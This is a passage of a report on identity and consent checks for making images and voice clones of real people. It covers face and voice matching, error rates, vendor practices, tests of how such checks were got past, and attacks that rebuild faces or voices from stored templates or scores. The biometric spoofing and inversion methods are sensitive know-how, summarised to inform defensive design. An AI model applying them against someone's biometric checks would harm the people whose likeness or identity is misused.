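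If Ruth's reference was recorded at 40 and she uploads a picture of herself at six, a non-match is almost no evidence that the child is someone else. A lower threshold for old pictures would accept more of them, but also more pictures of other children. The provider could shorten the age gaps by asking for photos from the years in between and comparing each with the next. But the result for the child's picture would then depend on the other uploads, and an error in any comparison could bring in the wrong person.

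### Edited, stylised and generated pictures

Light retouching may not much affect a matcher that can recognise someone in shadow. Heavy make-up, a filter that reshapes the jaw or an edit that makes Ruth look 20 years younger can lower the score. Someone can also raise the score dishonestly by morphing, or blending two faces, which is a risk for uploaded portraits as well as passports. Dan could blend enough of his own face into Ruth's portrait to match his reference, then ask for a video of someone who still looks a lot like her.

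According to Grother and colleagues, it is difficult to detect a morph from the picture alone, because detectors trained on one way of making morphs often miss morphs made in other ways. Detection is easier when the software can compare the suspicious picture with a live image of the person, which the provider of a self-check already has from enrolment.

NIST's one-to-one figures are for photographs, not cartoons, paintings or AI-generated portraits. A threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on passport photos may give a very different rate on cartoons. A picture that exaggerates Ruth's features or leaves most of them out may fail to match her, and one in a style that gives everyone the same large eyes and small nose may match many other people too. A provider would have to measure both error rates for each style it wanted to accept.

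The system can often avoid the problem by checking the photo before changing it. If Ruth uploads an ordinary portrait and asks for a watercolour version, the matcher can compare the original with her enrolled face, and the system can record that the watercolour came from a picture that passed. This doesn't help if she uploads a cartoon made elsewhere.

### Group photos

With a group photo, the system has to decide which face the request concerns. If it compares every face with Ruth's reference and accepts the picture when any one matches, Ruth could upload a photo of herself with Dan and ask for a video of Dan. The system should therefore apply the result to a single face and let the video generator animate only that one.

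Comparing every face in a picture with the enrolled face also makes a false match more likely. With 30 faces and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.3%. It would be higher at a family gathering, where many of the faces belong to relatives.

Faces in the back row may also be too small to compare reliably. The immigration photos in the twins study had a median of 42 pixels between the eyes, compared with 805 in the festival portraits. Faces in a wide shot of a wedding can easily have fewer than 42. The system could ask Ruth to tap her own face and then check only that crop, which would make clear who she is asking about and avoid scanning the other guests.

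### Google's complaint form

Google already compares live selfies with generated pictures, but it does so to help people object to the pictures. People can use its complaint form to report images and videos of their likeness that somebody else made or altered with the Gemini app without their consent. The person reporting must be at least 18, have a personal Google account and live in a region where selfie verification is available.

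The complainant uploads one image or video, and an automated system checks whether Google's AI made it. If not, the form can't be submitted. The complainant also completes a selfie and a liveness check, which Google uses to help verify that they are the person shown. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict or block the account of the user who made the content. Complainants can't use the form to request removal of the content, and they receive no further updates on the investigation.

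The form requires the same check as Ruth's request, but she says "this is me" to get a video made, while the complainant says it to have someone held to account. A false match might let a stranger complain about a picture that isn't of them, but it doesn't give them a video of anyone. A false non-match may leave a real victim without this remedy. This is a reason to set a looser threshold for complaints than for making videos, as long as someone reviews each complaint before Google acts on it.

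Victims are also likely to bring the pictures that are hardest to match, because whoever made them may have changed the person's age, body or style. Google's use of the comparison shows that the company considers such a check practical, but the form's page doesn't give error rates. A match also doesn't settle the complaint, because the person in the picture may have agreed to it and then changed their mind, or may have made it themselves on another account.

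### Photo checks on dating apps

Dating apps come closer to Ruth's case because they compare a live recording with the user's uploaded photos. Tinder's Face Check asks new users for a short video selfie, checks that a real person is present, and compares the face with their profile photos. Users who pass get a badge. Biometric Update's *Match Group making face liveness mandatory for US Tinder users* reports that Tinder had already launched the check in Colombia, Canada, Australia, India and several countries in Southeast Asia.

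Match Group, which owns Tinder, deletes the video soon after the review, according to its *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real and Match Their Profile Photos*. It keeps an encrypted "face map" and "face vector", which it uses to verify new photos, detect fraud and find duplicate accounts. Tinder's check is therefore one-to-one when a user adds a photo, but the search for duplicates compares that user's face with other people's.

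Match Group says that Face Check reduced users' exposure to "bad actors" by 60% and reports of suspicious behaviour by 40%. It measured exposure from a weighted random sample of profile views, and counted accounts involved in spam and scams as bad actors. These are large effects on users' experience, not measures of the software's accuracy in a laboratory. DatingNews reports that the company has since brought the check to Hinge, another of its apps.

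The figures come from the company itself and cover the whole process. Some of the drop probably came from the face comparison, which stops a scammer from using a model's photos. Some may have come from the liveness check, which stops bots, or from the search for duplicates, which makes it harder for someone with a banned account to return. Some people may also have given up when the app asked for their face. A scammer who uses his own photos would still pass, as would anyone whose honest profile was later used for fraud.

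Match Group's figures don't include the share of honest users whose photos failed to match. On a dating app, such a user can replace an old or heavily filtered photo with a recent one, and the people who see the profile may benefit. Replacing the picture may not help Ruth, because the one that fails may be the only one she wants to animate.

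## Comparing voices: spoken consent phrases and voiceprints

If Ruth wants to clone her voice, she uploads a recording of herself talking and writes "this is me", much as she did with her portrait. But a voice service can also ask her to read aloud a sentence she has never said before, which no old recording would contain. If the voice matches the one in her recording, the service has evidence that the speaker is taking part and knows about the clone. Several cloning companies now use some version of this test. The test depends on voice-matching software, which makes far more mistakes than the best face matchers.

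### From speech to a score

Speaker verification software cuts a recording into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures the energy in each frame at different frequencies. A neural network then turns the frames into lists of numbers that describe the voice. In the typical design described in *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a pooling step combines these lists into one, often by calculating the average of each number and how much it varies over the recording. A final layer converts the result into an embedding of fixed length. A three-second clip and a half-hour interview therefore produce embeddings of the same length, and the software can compare them using cosine similarity, as with face embeddings. Companies often call a voice embedding a "voiceprint" or "voice signature".

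Ideally, the embedding would depend only on who is talking and not on what they say. When the clip is short, Yin and colleagues point out, it is hard to separate the speaker's identity from the particular sounds in the clip and the conditions in the room. Averaging over more speech helps. If the error in each frame were random and independent, with a typical size of σ, the error in the average of n frames would be

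σ / √n

Cutting a clip from three seconds to half a second leaves a sixth of the frames, so if the frames were independent, the error would be √6, or about 2.4, times as large. In practice neighbouring frames often belong to the same vowel, so they aren't independent, and a half-second clip contains only a handful of distinct samples of the voice.

Microsoft's former speaker recognition service offered two kinds of check. In a fixed-phrase (or "text-dependent") check, the user picked a passphrase from a set list, said it at enrolment and repeated it at each later check. The software checked both the phrase and the voice. Because the enrolment recording and the new one contain the same sounds, a difference between them is more likely to come from the speaker, so a short clip can be enough. But anyone who records Ruth saying her passphrase can play it back.

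In a free-speech ("text-independent") check, the user can say anything, and the software scores only the voice. A cloning service that issues a new phrase each time needs this kind of check, because the recording Ruth uploads won't contain that phrase.

### Error rates outside the standard test

For voices, researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set so that both kinds of error are equally common. The standard test is VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, mostly in English, from online videos. A leading system has an equal error rate of 0.14% on VoxCeleb, according to *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026). That rate would be good enough for many purposes if it held on other speech.

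That result doesn't hold on other recordings. Shangguan and colleagues ran 18 publicly available systems on about 9.15 million pairs of recordings, sorted into 11 groups by kind of difficulty. The best system, which uses the same underlying speech model as the system that scored 0.14%, averaged 9.96% across the groups. The table shows some of their results.

| Recordings compared | Systems | Equal error rate |
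|---|---|---|
| All 11 groups | Best of 18 | 9.96% |
| Different genres, such as an interview and a song | Strongest five | 26–27% |
| Speakers with varied accents or dialects | Strongest five | 20–22% |
| Clips of half a second | Average of 18 | 31–36% |
| Clips of three seconds | Average of 18 | 5–16% |
| Several people talking at once, light overlap | Average of 18 | 5–15% |
| Several people talking at once, heavy overlap | Average of 18 | 18–30% |

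The ranges for short clips and overlapping speech come from different collections. Three-second clips from VoxCeleb gave an average error of 4.7%, but clips of the same length from CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, gave 15.6%. Most of the systems had trained on VoxCeleb, which may partly explain their lower error on it. Shangguan and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in difficulty, and that their groups don't isolate a single cause. They also used the systems as published, without adjusting the scores for each kind of recording. A company that tuned a system on its own customers' recordings could probably do better.

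Retraining helps particularly with short clips. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard system's equal error rate rose from 2.4% with three seconds of speech to 18.4% with one second. Retraining on short clips cut the one-second rate to 10.3%, and a module that fills in missing features from a stored archive cut it to 8.3%. A consent phrase that takes at least five seconds to read largely avoids this problem.

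Background noise and ageing affect some systems much more than others. Shangguan and colleagues compared two systems with the same basic design, one trained on VoxCeleb and the other on Chinese speech. With noise and echo, the VoxCeleb system had an error rate of 6.5% and the Chinese-trained system 23.5%. When the recordings were made years apart, the rates were 3.6% and 12.3%. The training data may therefore matter as much as noise or ageing.

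The benchmark also includes 200,000 pairs that test a change of language. The 18 systems' average error on these pairs was below about 15.5%, so this group was not among the hardest. Still, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) notes that developers have to retune their software by hand for different languages, noise and recording devices, which takes time. A service can avoid a change of language by asking Ruth to read her phrase in the language of her recording.

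OpenSVBench has no group for illness, but a cold or a sore throat can interfere with voice matching. Plushcap's *Marco van Hylckama Vlieg's AI-enhanced recovery talk* summarises the case of a speaker who lost much of his voice to a respiratory virus after promising to give a talk. He uploaded an hour of earlier recordings to clone his healthy voice, but had trouble when the cloning service asked him to verify it with his damaged one. Staff approved the clone manually, and he used it to give the talk.

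At an equal error rate of 10%, a system accepts one impostor in ten and rejects one honest user in ten. NIST's limit on false matches for faces is 1 in 10,000. To meet that limit with today's voice comparison, a cloning service would have to set a much stricter threshold and turn away far more than a tenth of its honest customers, at least when the two recordings differ as much as those in the benchmark. It makes more sense to use voice comparison as one of several checks.

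### Asking the speaker to read a new phrase

A full consent-phrase check has four steps:

1. The service issues a phrase, preferably a new one each time.
2. The speaker reads it aloud into a microphone.
3. Speech recognition software transcribes the reading and compares it with the phrase.
4. Speaker verification software compares the voice in the reading with the voice in the audio to be cloned.

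Unlike a self-check on a face, this check doesn't require the user to have enrolled. The reading serves as the reference, as the consent video does at Synthesia. A match means that the person who read the phrase is probably the person in the recording, but not necessarily the account's owner. Ruth could read the phrase for a clone her assistant is making, which is useful if she has agreed to it.

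The check is also of little use for identifying strangers. If Dan wanted to compare a clip of an unknown caller with clips of 300 employees, a consent check would require the caller to read out a phrase generated moments earlier. A general assistant that refuses to identify speakers could therefore pass Ruth's request to such a check without giving Dan a way to identify anyone.

Suppose instead that Dan wants to clone Ruth's voice from a webinar. The table shows the result of each of his options if the software makes no mistakes.

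| What Dan submits as the reading | Are the words right? | Does the voice match? |
|---|---|---|
| His own reading of the phrase | Yes | No |
| A clip of Ruth from the webinar | No | Yes |
| Words cut from the webinar and joined together | Only if she happened to say them all | Probably |
| A clone of Ruth, made with other software, reading the phrase | Yes | Yes, if the clone is good |

The service has to check both the words and the voice. The first attempt would pass if the service checked only the words, and the second would pass if it checked only the voice. The last attempt passes both checks.

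The wording of the phrase also matters. If Ruth reads out six random digits, she may not know why Dan wanted them. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a design from the AI model host Hugging Face, recommends that the speaker explicitly give consent and name the model that will clone their voice. It also recommends using a sentence the speaker has never said before and recording it directly through the microphone, with no option to upload a file. Hugging Face accepts that somebody could still generate the sentence with other software.

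### How Microsoft, ElevenLabs and Speechify check consent

Microsoft sells two ways to clone a voice. "Personal voice" needs only a short sample, while "custom voice" trains a model on a larger set of recordings. Both require a statement in which the speaker gives their own name and the company's, and acknowledges that the company will use the recordings to make a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft publishes the wording, and customers may record the statement live or upload a file. The statement must be in the same language as the training audio.

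Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech* says the company may transcribe the statement to check it against the script. Microsoft may also compute voice signatures from the statement and the training audio to see whether they match "with reasonable confidence". For custom voice, it picks the training audio for this comparison at random from the customer's recordings. This makes it more likely to catch a customer who puts a consenting speaker's clips at the front of a large batch and somebody else's behind them. However, the document says only that Microsoft "may" make the comparison, so the company is free to skip it.

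Because the wording is fixed, Dan could prepare a forged statement in advance and upload it. Including the company name gives some protection against reuse, since a statement Ruth recorded for one firm won't work for another. Microsoft also offers a trial version of custom voice for demonstrations, and the speaker must record a further statement agreeing to wider use before the customer can deploy the voice. This helps keep the voice to the uses the speaker agreed to, which a biometric match can't check.

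Microsoft retired its speaker recognition service for customers on 30 September 2025 and gave no reason in the announcement. Its current instructions for personal voice still describe using the consent statement to verify that the speaker is the person in the training data. OpenAI also uses voice comparison for a narrow purpose of its own, checking GPT-4o's output against preset voices.

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs also sells two kinds of clone. Its instant clones need less than two minutes of audio, while its professional clones train on about 30 minutes and sound more consistent. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* states that both include a "voice captcha", meant to confirm that the user is the person in the samples. In its developer documentation, *Get PVC verification captcha* describes how software fetches the captcha for a professional clone. The software then sends back an audio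 recording of the user.

ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify* says that a user who fails every attempt can try again after 24 hours or ask support to look into it. The limit is sensible because unlimited attempts would favour an impostor. ElevenLabs also advises users to make sure the microphone recording sounds similar to the uploaded audio. Someone who uploads a studio podcast and then reads the captcha into a laptop in a kitchen may fail only because the two recordings sound different.

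ElevenLabs acknowledges that the captcha can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person making the request, only that this person was present and took part.

Speechify used to accept a speaker's full name and email address from developers as proof of consent to voice cloning, though anyone could type those in. It switched this method off for every customer on 23 September 2026. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement. The developer requests a phrase for a named speaker, records the speaker reading it, and sends the recording with the voice sample. Each phrase works once, only for that customer, and soon expires. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words, and returns a separate error if the reader isn't the person whose voice is to be cloned.

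Speechify normally gives developers 12 months' notice of such a change. It gave much less this time because it considered cloning without a consent check "a safety liability". Voices that customers had already cloned still work, including any cloned without permission.

| | Microsoft | ElevenLabs | Speechify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker reads | A published statement with their name and the company's | A captcha that the service issues | A new phrase that works once |
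| How developers or customers supply the reading | Live recording or uploaded file | Recording through the website, or a file from the developer's software | A file from the developer's software |
| Comparison with the voice to be cloned | Microsoft may run one | Part of verification | Required |

Speechify's phrase is harder to prepare for than Microsoft's statement. But all three companies accept audio files in at least one way, so they can't be sure the sound came from a microphone.

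### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an investigation of voice-cloning software from six companies. Its testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, as a stranger might with a clip from social media. The report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps to prevent cloning without permission.

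At those four, testers only had to tick a box confirming they had the legal right to clone the voice, or make a similar statement, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The prices in the table come from NBC Miami.

| Product | What it required | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | The user's own statement | $5 |
| Speechify | The user's own statement | Free |
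| PlayHT | The user's own statement | Free |
| Lovo | The user's own statement | Free |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | $1 |
| Descript | A recording of a specific consent statement | Free |

Testers got past Resemble AI's requirement by playing the existing audio from a computer into the microphone. NBC Miami therefore counted five products with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards". Descript did best, because an old clip of the victim wouldn't contain the consent statement. A tester would have needed another company's software to fake the statement, and four of the other five products in the study would have allowed this on the user's word alone.

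Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the limitations of the Consumer Reports study, which include a small sample, reliance on companies' self-reports, and some companies not responding. These limitations matter less for the study's main finding than they would for an estimate of how often people misuse the software, because one successful clone is enough to show that a product let the testers clone a voice without checking for consent.

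Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that ElevenLabs, in its reply, listed the voice captcha among its existing safeguards. The testers, however, had only needed to tick a box. Both accounts may be accurate, because the testers' $5 probably bought an instant clone and the captcha may have applied only to professional clones at the time. ElevenLabs also said that it screens customers and blocks attempts to clone the voices of hundreds of public figures, though that block doesn't protect Ruth, who isn't famous.

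At least three of the six products have changed since. ElevenLabs now describes verification for both kinds of clone. *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta confirmed it had bought PlayAI, the company behind PlayHT. PlayHT shut down on 31 December 2025, according to its competitor ElevenLabs. The results for Lovo, Resemble AI and Descript date from March 2025, and those products may have changed too.

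On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Working with law students from UCLA, the group had tested Speechify Studio, the company's voice-over software. By then Studio asked users to read a script aloud, but it accepted a recording of different words when the testers played one, according to the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Users could also skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the message of a fake robocall that had told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the 2024 primary.

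The complaint presents one side's allegations, but it describes its test in enough detail for others to repeat it. It shows why the third step of a consent check matters. If nobody compares the recording with the script, the script looks like a safeguard to users but stops only people who choose to follow it.

Speechify had already begun to tighten some of its rules in July, when it required its staff to approve each cloned voice before developers could use it with one of its newer models, while it evaluated "stronger safeguards", according to Speechify's *API*. Two older models still accepted clones without approval. The September change then added the new phrase and the voice comparison for developers. Speechify also refuses cloning requests sent from servers in some jurisdictions. The migration guide covers software that developers connect to, so it doesn't establish that Studio has fixed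 the problem the complaint describes.

Consumer Reports had recommended unique spoken consent statements and watermarks in generated audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Speechify's new check closely follows the recommendation on consent statements. Watermarks would help against the attack that a spoken statement can't stop.

### When a cloned voice reads the phrase

A good clone of Ruth's voice defeats the voice comparison because cloning software reproduces the frequencies, rhythm and other features that make her recognisable, and verification software measures many of the same features. A high score for the clone is correct, in that the audio does sound like her. A better matcher may well score a good clone higher, so improving the comparison doesn't solve the problem.

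The service needs a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech. ASVspoof, a series of research challenges, tests such detectors. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes the latest collection of recordings, ASVspoof 5, which is larger than earlier ones and includes more advanced attacks. Developers train their detectors on speech from eight text-to-speech systems and tune them on eight further attacks, three of which convert one person's voice into another's. The final test uses 16 attacks, some of which add changes designed to fool the detector. The organisers also compress real and fake recordings in various ways, as phones and websites do, which can hide the traces a detector relies on.

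Detectors do very well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and much worse on others. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) combined a detector with a voice matcher. On SpoofCeleb, the collection that supplied the detector's training data, the detector had an equal error rate of 0.16% and the combined system 2.08%. A score that weighs together rejected users, accepted strangers and accepted fakes, where lower is better, was 0.04 on SpoofCeleb and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), which describes detectors built for that challenge, also warns that existing detectors tend to overfit, or learn the peculiarities of their training data.

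This is a serious weakness for a consent check, because Dan chooses the cloning software. If one program fails, he can try another, including one released after the service last trained its detector. The service would have to keep collecting fakes from new programs. Limiting attempts helps here too, because it restricts how many programs Dan can try.

Watermarks would make cloned speech easier to detect. If the program that Dan used to clone Ruth's voice left a mark in the audio, and the second service could read it, the service could reject the reading straight away. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it was adding signed metadata to its audio, but metadata usually disappears when somebody plays the sound aloud and records it again. A mark in the sound could survive that. Neither helps if Dan clones the voice on his own computer with software that adds no mark.

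Consent phrases are still useful because many people who misuse a voice are not determined. In the 2025 test, someone with a clip and a few minutes could clone a colleague's voice by ticking a box. A phrase check forces the same person to find a second tool, clone the voice there, and knowingly forge a statement of consent. Speechify keeps the reading as its record of consent, so a forgery would also leave evidence. The phrase protects least against lucrative crimes, such as fraud against a bank or a family, because a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars will take the extra step.

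So a service shouldn't treat a matched phrase as equally strong evidence as a matched face from a live, well-secured camera. If the service asks for a video of the speaker reading the phrase, as Synthesia does, an impostor has to fake the face and the voice together. But the service then also records the faces of people who only wanted to clone a voice.

### Users who have lost their voice

Suppose Ruth develops motor neurone disease (MND), known in the US as ALS, which destroys muscle control. She can no longer speak, but she has old recordings and wants a device to talk in the voice her family remembers. She has as good a reason as anyone to clone her own voice, but she is the only person in this report's examples who can't read a consent phrase aloud.

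People in her position have been rebuilding their voices for years. Pat Quinn, who helped make the Ice Bucket Challenge famous, hadn't saved recordings for this purpose before he lost his speech to ALS. In 2018 a group called Project Revoice cloned his voice from interviews he had given about the challenge (Mukherjee, 2018). Quinn said he had often avoided conversations because he disliked his old computer voice so much. Tim Green, a former American football player with ALS, presents his podcast with a voice cloned from old recordings, according to ElevenLabs' *Reclaiming a voice*.

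ElevenLabs offers free licences to people with permanent speech loss. Its *Expanding access* page explains that they or their clinicians can apply on the company's website and choose a non-profit organisation that covers their region and diagnosis. In Britain, the MND Association's *Voice banking services comparison chart* (2025) tells people with motor neurone disease to ask the charity for a code before they register with ElevenLabs. A health or social care professional who supports them can request it for them.

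The recordings are often short, noisy and decades old. ElevenLabs' *Impact Voice Lab* tells applicants that they don't need to record anything new, and matches them with volunteers who clean up the audio for a professional clone. Such a clone normally requires the captcha, but someone who can't speak, or whose voice has changed too much to match, has to ask for manual verification instead. Tessl's *PVC verification*, a copy of ElevenLabs' documentation for developers, describes how to submit supporting documents with the request. Staff approved Van Hylckama Vlieg's clone after a similar review, although his voice loss was temporary.

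Without the spoken phrase, a reviewer has to establish by other means that Ruth agrees to the clone and that the voice on the tapes is hers. She can confirm her agreement easily if she can type or use an eye-tracking device. It is harder to confirm that the voice is hers. A letter from her doctor shows that she has lost her speech, and a code from a charity shows that somebody there has dealt with the application, but neither shows whose voice is on the recordings. If Dan had MND, he could obtain both and upload Ruth's webinar.

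Old video can close much of this gap. If Ruth has video of herself speaking before she fell ill, a reviewer can compare the face in it with her face on a live call and confirm that the voice belongs to the person on screen. A speech therapist who knew her before she lost her voice could also confirm that the voice is hers. If someone has only audio, the reviewer may have to rely on relatives and on where the recordings came from, such as a voicemail account in the person's name.

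Microsoft and Speechify both require a recording of the speaker, and their instructions give no alternative for someone who can't make one. Ruth could have a speech device read Speechify's phrase, but the voice wouldn't match. Because Microsoft's wording is fixed, someone who has just received a diagnosis could record the statement while they can still speak and upload it when they need the clone, provided they already know which company will make the clone. A phrase that expires within minutes makes forgery harder, but nobody can record it in advance.

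Far fewer people need this help than might want to clone a voice for fun, so a company can afford to have staff review each case. An impostor could try to deceive the reviewer with a sad story and forged papers, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that links the person to the recordings as well as proof of illness. Refusing everyone who can't read a phrase would keep out some impostors, but it would also turn away the people to whom a cloned voice matters most.

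## What is kept after the check, and what it can reveal

After Ruth's portrait passes the check and she gets her video, the provider may still hold up to five records of the check, any of which a thief could use.

| Record | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|
| Selfie video | Ruth's face from several angles, and often her voice and the room behind her. Someone could make a fake video from it or try it on another company's liveness check. |
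| Document image | Her legal name, date of birth, address and licence number, next to her photo |
| Template | Numbers that let software recognise her and often let it rebuild her face |
| Score | Very little alone, but many scores against one template can give the template away |
| Log | Which account asked for a check, when, and perhaps from where |

Deleting all five doesn't remove Ruth's face from the provider's computers if her portrait and the finished video stay in her chat history. Anyone who can open either file can compute a new template from it. An uploaded portrait alone might show anybody, but a thief who sees that the check was passed learns that the face probably belongs to the person who wrote that account's conversations.

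### What intruders have taken from identity checks

At the end of August 2026, a new service on the dark web began selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the US and Canada, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (2026). Brian Krebs, who writes the site, searched the service for friends and relatives who had given him permission. He found nine, all of whom had travelled on or very near the dates stamped on their scans. Several had handed over their licences at a car-hire desk. The evidence pointed to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity cards for hire firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries. The sellers said they had been copying new data for over a year, and Krebs saw the number of licences on offer grow by nearly 400,000 in a day.

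In a notice on 4 September, IDScan confirmed that an intruder may have copied customers' data, including names and licence numbers. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the company didn't say how many people were affected and told search engines not to list the notice.

Staff had scanned these cards at counters, so the breach does not show how well companies protect selfies and templates. But Krebs could use details in the log, such as date stamps, to work out where people had been, which the cards alone would not have shown. His stamp and his mother's were only seconds apart because they had given their licences to the same clerk.

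Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reported a smaller breach, in which an intruder at an outside contractor may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users of the chat service. The contractor used the documents to review appeals about age. A face check would create the same kind of risk, because some of the honest users it wrongly rejects will send documents to a human reviewer. Reducing false non-matches therefore also reduces the number of documents a provider has to protect.

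Outsiders can't easily check whether a company deletes images as promised. In 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found 9,042,977 image files that anyone could open online, from ClarityCheck, a service that looks people up by their picture. Biometric Update's *ClarityCheck's exposed biometric databases present major identity theft, fraud risk* notes that the company's terms promised to delete uploads after 14 days. The age of the files isn't public, so the company may have kept its promise, but only if it received about 650,000 images a day. Fowler didn't claim that anyone had misused the files.

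Intruders have also taken biometric data itself. Between November 2025 and February 2026, they copied data on about 1.8 million people from New York City's public hospitals, including fingerprints and palm prints, according to TechRadar's *NYC Health + Hospitals data breach*. The number of people whose prints they took is unknown.

### Why a leaked template stays useful

People can replace a stolen password but not their face. Larry Baldwin, a security researcher who found his own licence on sale, told KrebsOnSecurity that the leak could endanger people in hiding, who can't change their looks enough to fool modern matching software.

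If two companies use the same face matcher, a thief who has both databases can compare their templates directly. These templates are embeddings, which people often regard as anonymous because they contain no pixels, according to *DiffMI* (2025). Suppose a general assistant and a dating app each have a million users. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching the dating app's database for one assistant user returns about one wrong person on average, plus the right one if they are there. The best matchers miss fewer than 0.2% of genuine pairs at that setting when people face the camera on purpose, as they do at enrolment. The thief would usually be left with two or three accounts, and a first name or a city could identify the right one.

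If the companies use different matchers, the thief can't compare their templates directly. But he can reconstruct a face from one template and run the other company's matcher on it.

### Rebuilding a face from its template

Researchers use template inversion to generate a picture of a face from its embedding. They run a face matcher on a large collection of photos and record each photo's embedding. They then train a second network to turn these embeddings into pictures of faces whose own embeddings are close to the originals. They only need to be able to run the matcher, not to know how it works internally. The second network produces a new picture rather than recovering the original photo, because it has to fill in details such as the background.

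In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) trained separate parts of their network to draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin before combining them. They used 70,000 photos for training and tested on people from other collections. The templates came from ArcFace, the matcher Deng proposed. The table shows how often a matcher accepted the rebuilt face as the right person, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

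| Rebuilt face compared with | Accepted |
|---|---|
| The photo behind the template | 99.9% |
| Other photos of the same person | 95% |
| Other photos of the same person, using a different matcher | 94% |
| Other photos of the same person, in a collection with large age differences | about 33% |

The third row matters most for linking databases, because changing the matcher gave little protection in this test. But the success rate depended on which matcher made the template. With templates from ElasticFace, another matcher, the rebuilt faces matched other photos of the person 74% of the time.

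In a survey, 85% of participants thought these rebuilt faces looked more like the originals than faces rebuilt by three earlier methods did. The survey compared the methods with one another, so it doesn't show how often a colleague would recognise Ruth from her rebuilt face.

The thief in that experiment knew which matcher had made the templates. In October, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested an attack without that knowledge. They trained one system on five kinds of template, then gave it templates from six matchers not used in training. The matchers accepted 25–37% of the rebuilt faces when comparing them with the original photo, and 15–17% when comparing them with other photos of the same person. For four earlier methods, the acceptance rate against the original photo was about 0.1%, the same as for random faces at that threshold.

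Both experiments used a threshold ten times looser than NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, so fewer rebuilt faces would pass a stricter check. They also used unprotected templates, and a still picture would have to get past any liveness check. But a thief may want to identify a user rather than log in as them. Ruth's portrait is already on her company's website, so he would learn little from a rebuilt version. A user who talks to an assistant about an illness under a false name has much more to lose, because the thief could put the rebuilt face into a public face search engine and perhaps find the user's real name.

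### Rebuilding a voice from its template or its scores

Voice templates have the same weakness. In *Voxstructor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2021) rebuilt voices from voiceprints and found that the results fooled speaker verification about as often as clones made from real recordings. A voice template can also reveal things about the speaker without any rebuilding. In one test setting in *VoxGuard* (2025), simple classifiers identified accent and gender almost perfectly from the embeddings of speech that software had altered to hide the speaker.

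A thief may be able to work out a template from similarity scores without stealing it, because each score depends on the stored numbers. Suppose a template has only two numbers, and the score is the sum of products described earlier. If a sample with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.6 and another with (0, 1) scores 0.8, the template must be (0.6, 0.8). Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but an approximate answer can be enough.

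Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, used this principle to attack five openly available speaker verification systems without any recording of the person they were imitating. After 50 scores, they produced a voice that passed 62–92% of the time at a lenient threshold, depending on the system, and 17–60% at a stricter one. When they kept adjusting the voice after each score, they succeeded with all 100 target recordings on every system, using about 300 scores on average at the lenient threshold and 800 at the stricter one.

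The tests didn't include commercial services or try to beat liveness checks, so these rates don't apply directly to a bank or a cloning company. The result still strengthens the case for showing users only a yes or no. At five attempts a day, an impostor who could see his scores would have 50 of them in ten days. The result also means that stored scores are more sensitive than they look, particularly if the log keeps them alongside the recordings that produced them. *DiffMI* warns that many commercial services return embeddings or similarity scores to the software that calls them.

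### Three criteria for a protected template

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric information, sets out three properties that a stored record should have:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can work back from the record to the person's face or voice.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell whether records in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Renewability:** the provider can cancel a leaked record and make a new, different one from the same face.

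An ordinary template has none of these. Encrypting the database helps if someone steals a disk, but a normal matcher has to decrypt the template for each comparison, so an intruder on the running server may be able to read it.

One remedy is a revocable transform, which scrambles the template with a secret key. In the earlier example, Ruth's reference (2, 1, 2) and her portrait (3, 6, 2) scored 0.76. If the key is "move the first number to the end, then change the sign of the new first number", the reference becomes (−1, 2, 2) and the portrait becomes (−6, 2, 3). The products of the paired numbers still add up to 16, so the score is still 0.76 and the matcher loses no accuracy.

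If the scrambled template leaks, the provider can switch to a new key, such as "change the sign of the third number". Ruth's reference is then (2, 1, −2), which scores −0.44 against the stolen version, so the thief can't use the old record with the new system. The scrambling takes almost no time, but a thief who also steals the key can undo it. Some transforms discard information so that nobody can fully reverse them even with the key, but they also lose some of what the matcher uses to tell people apart.

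### Fuzzy commitment in nine bits

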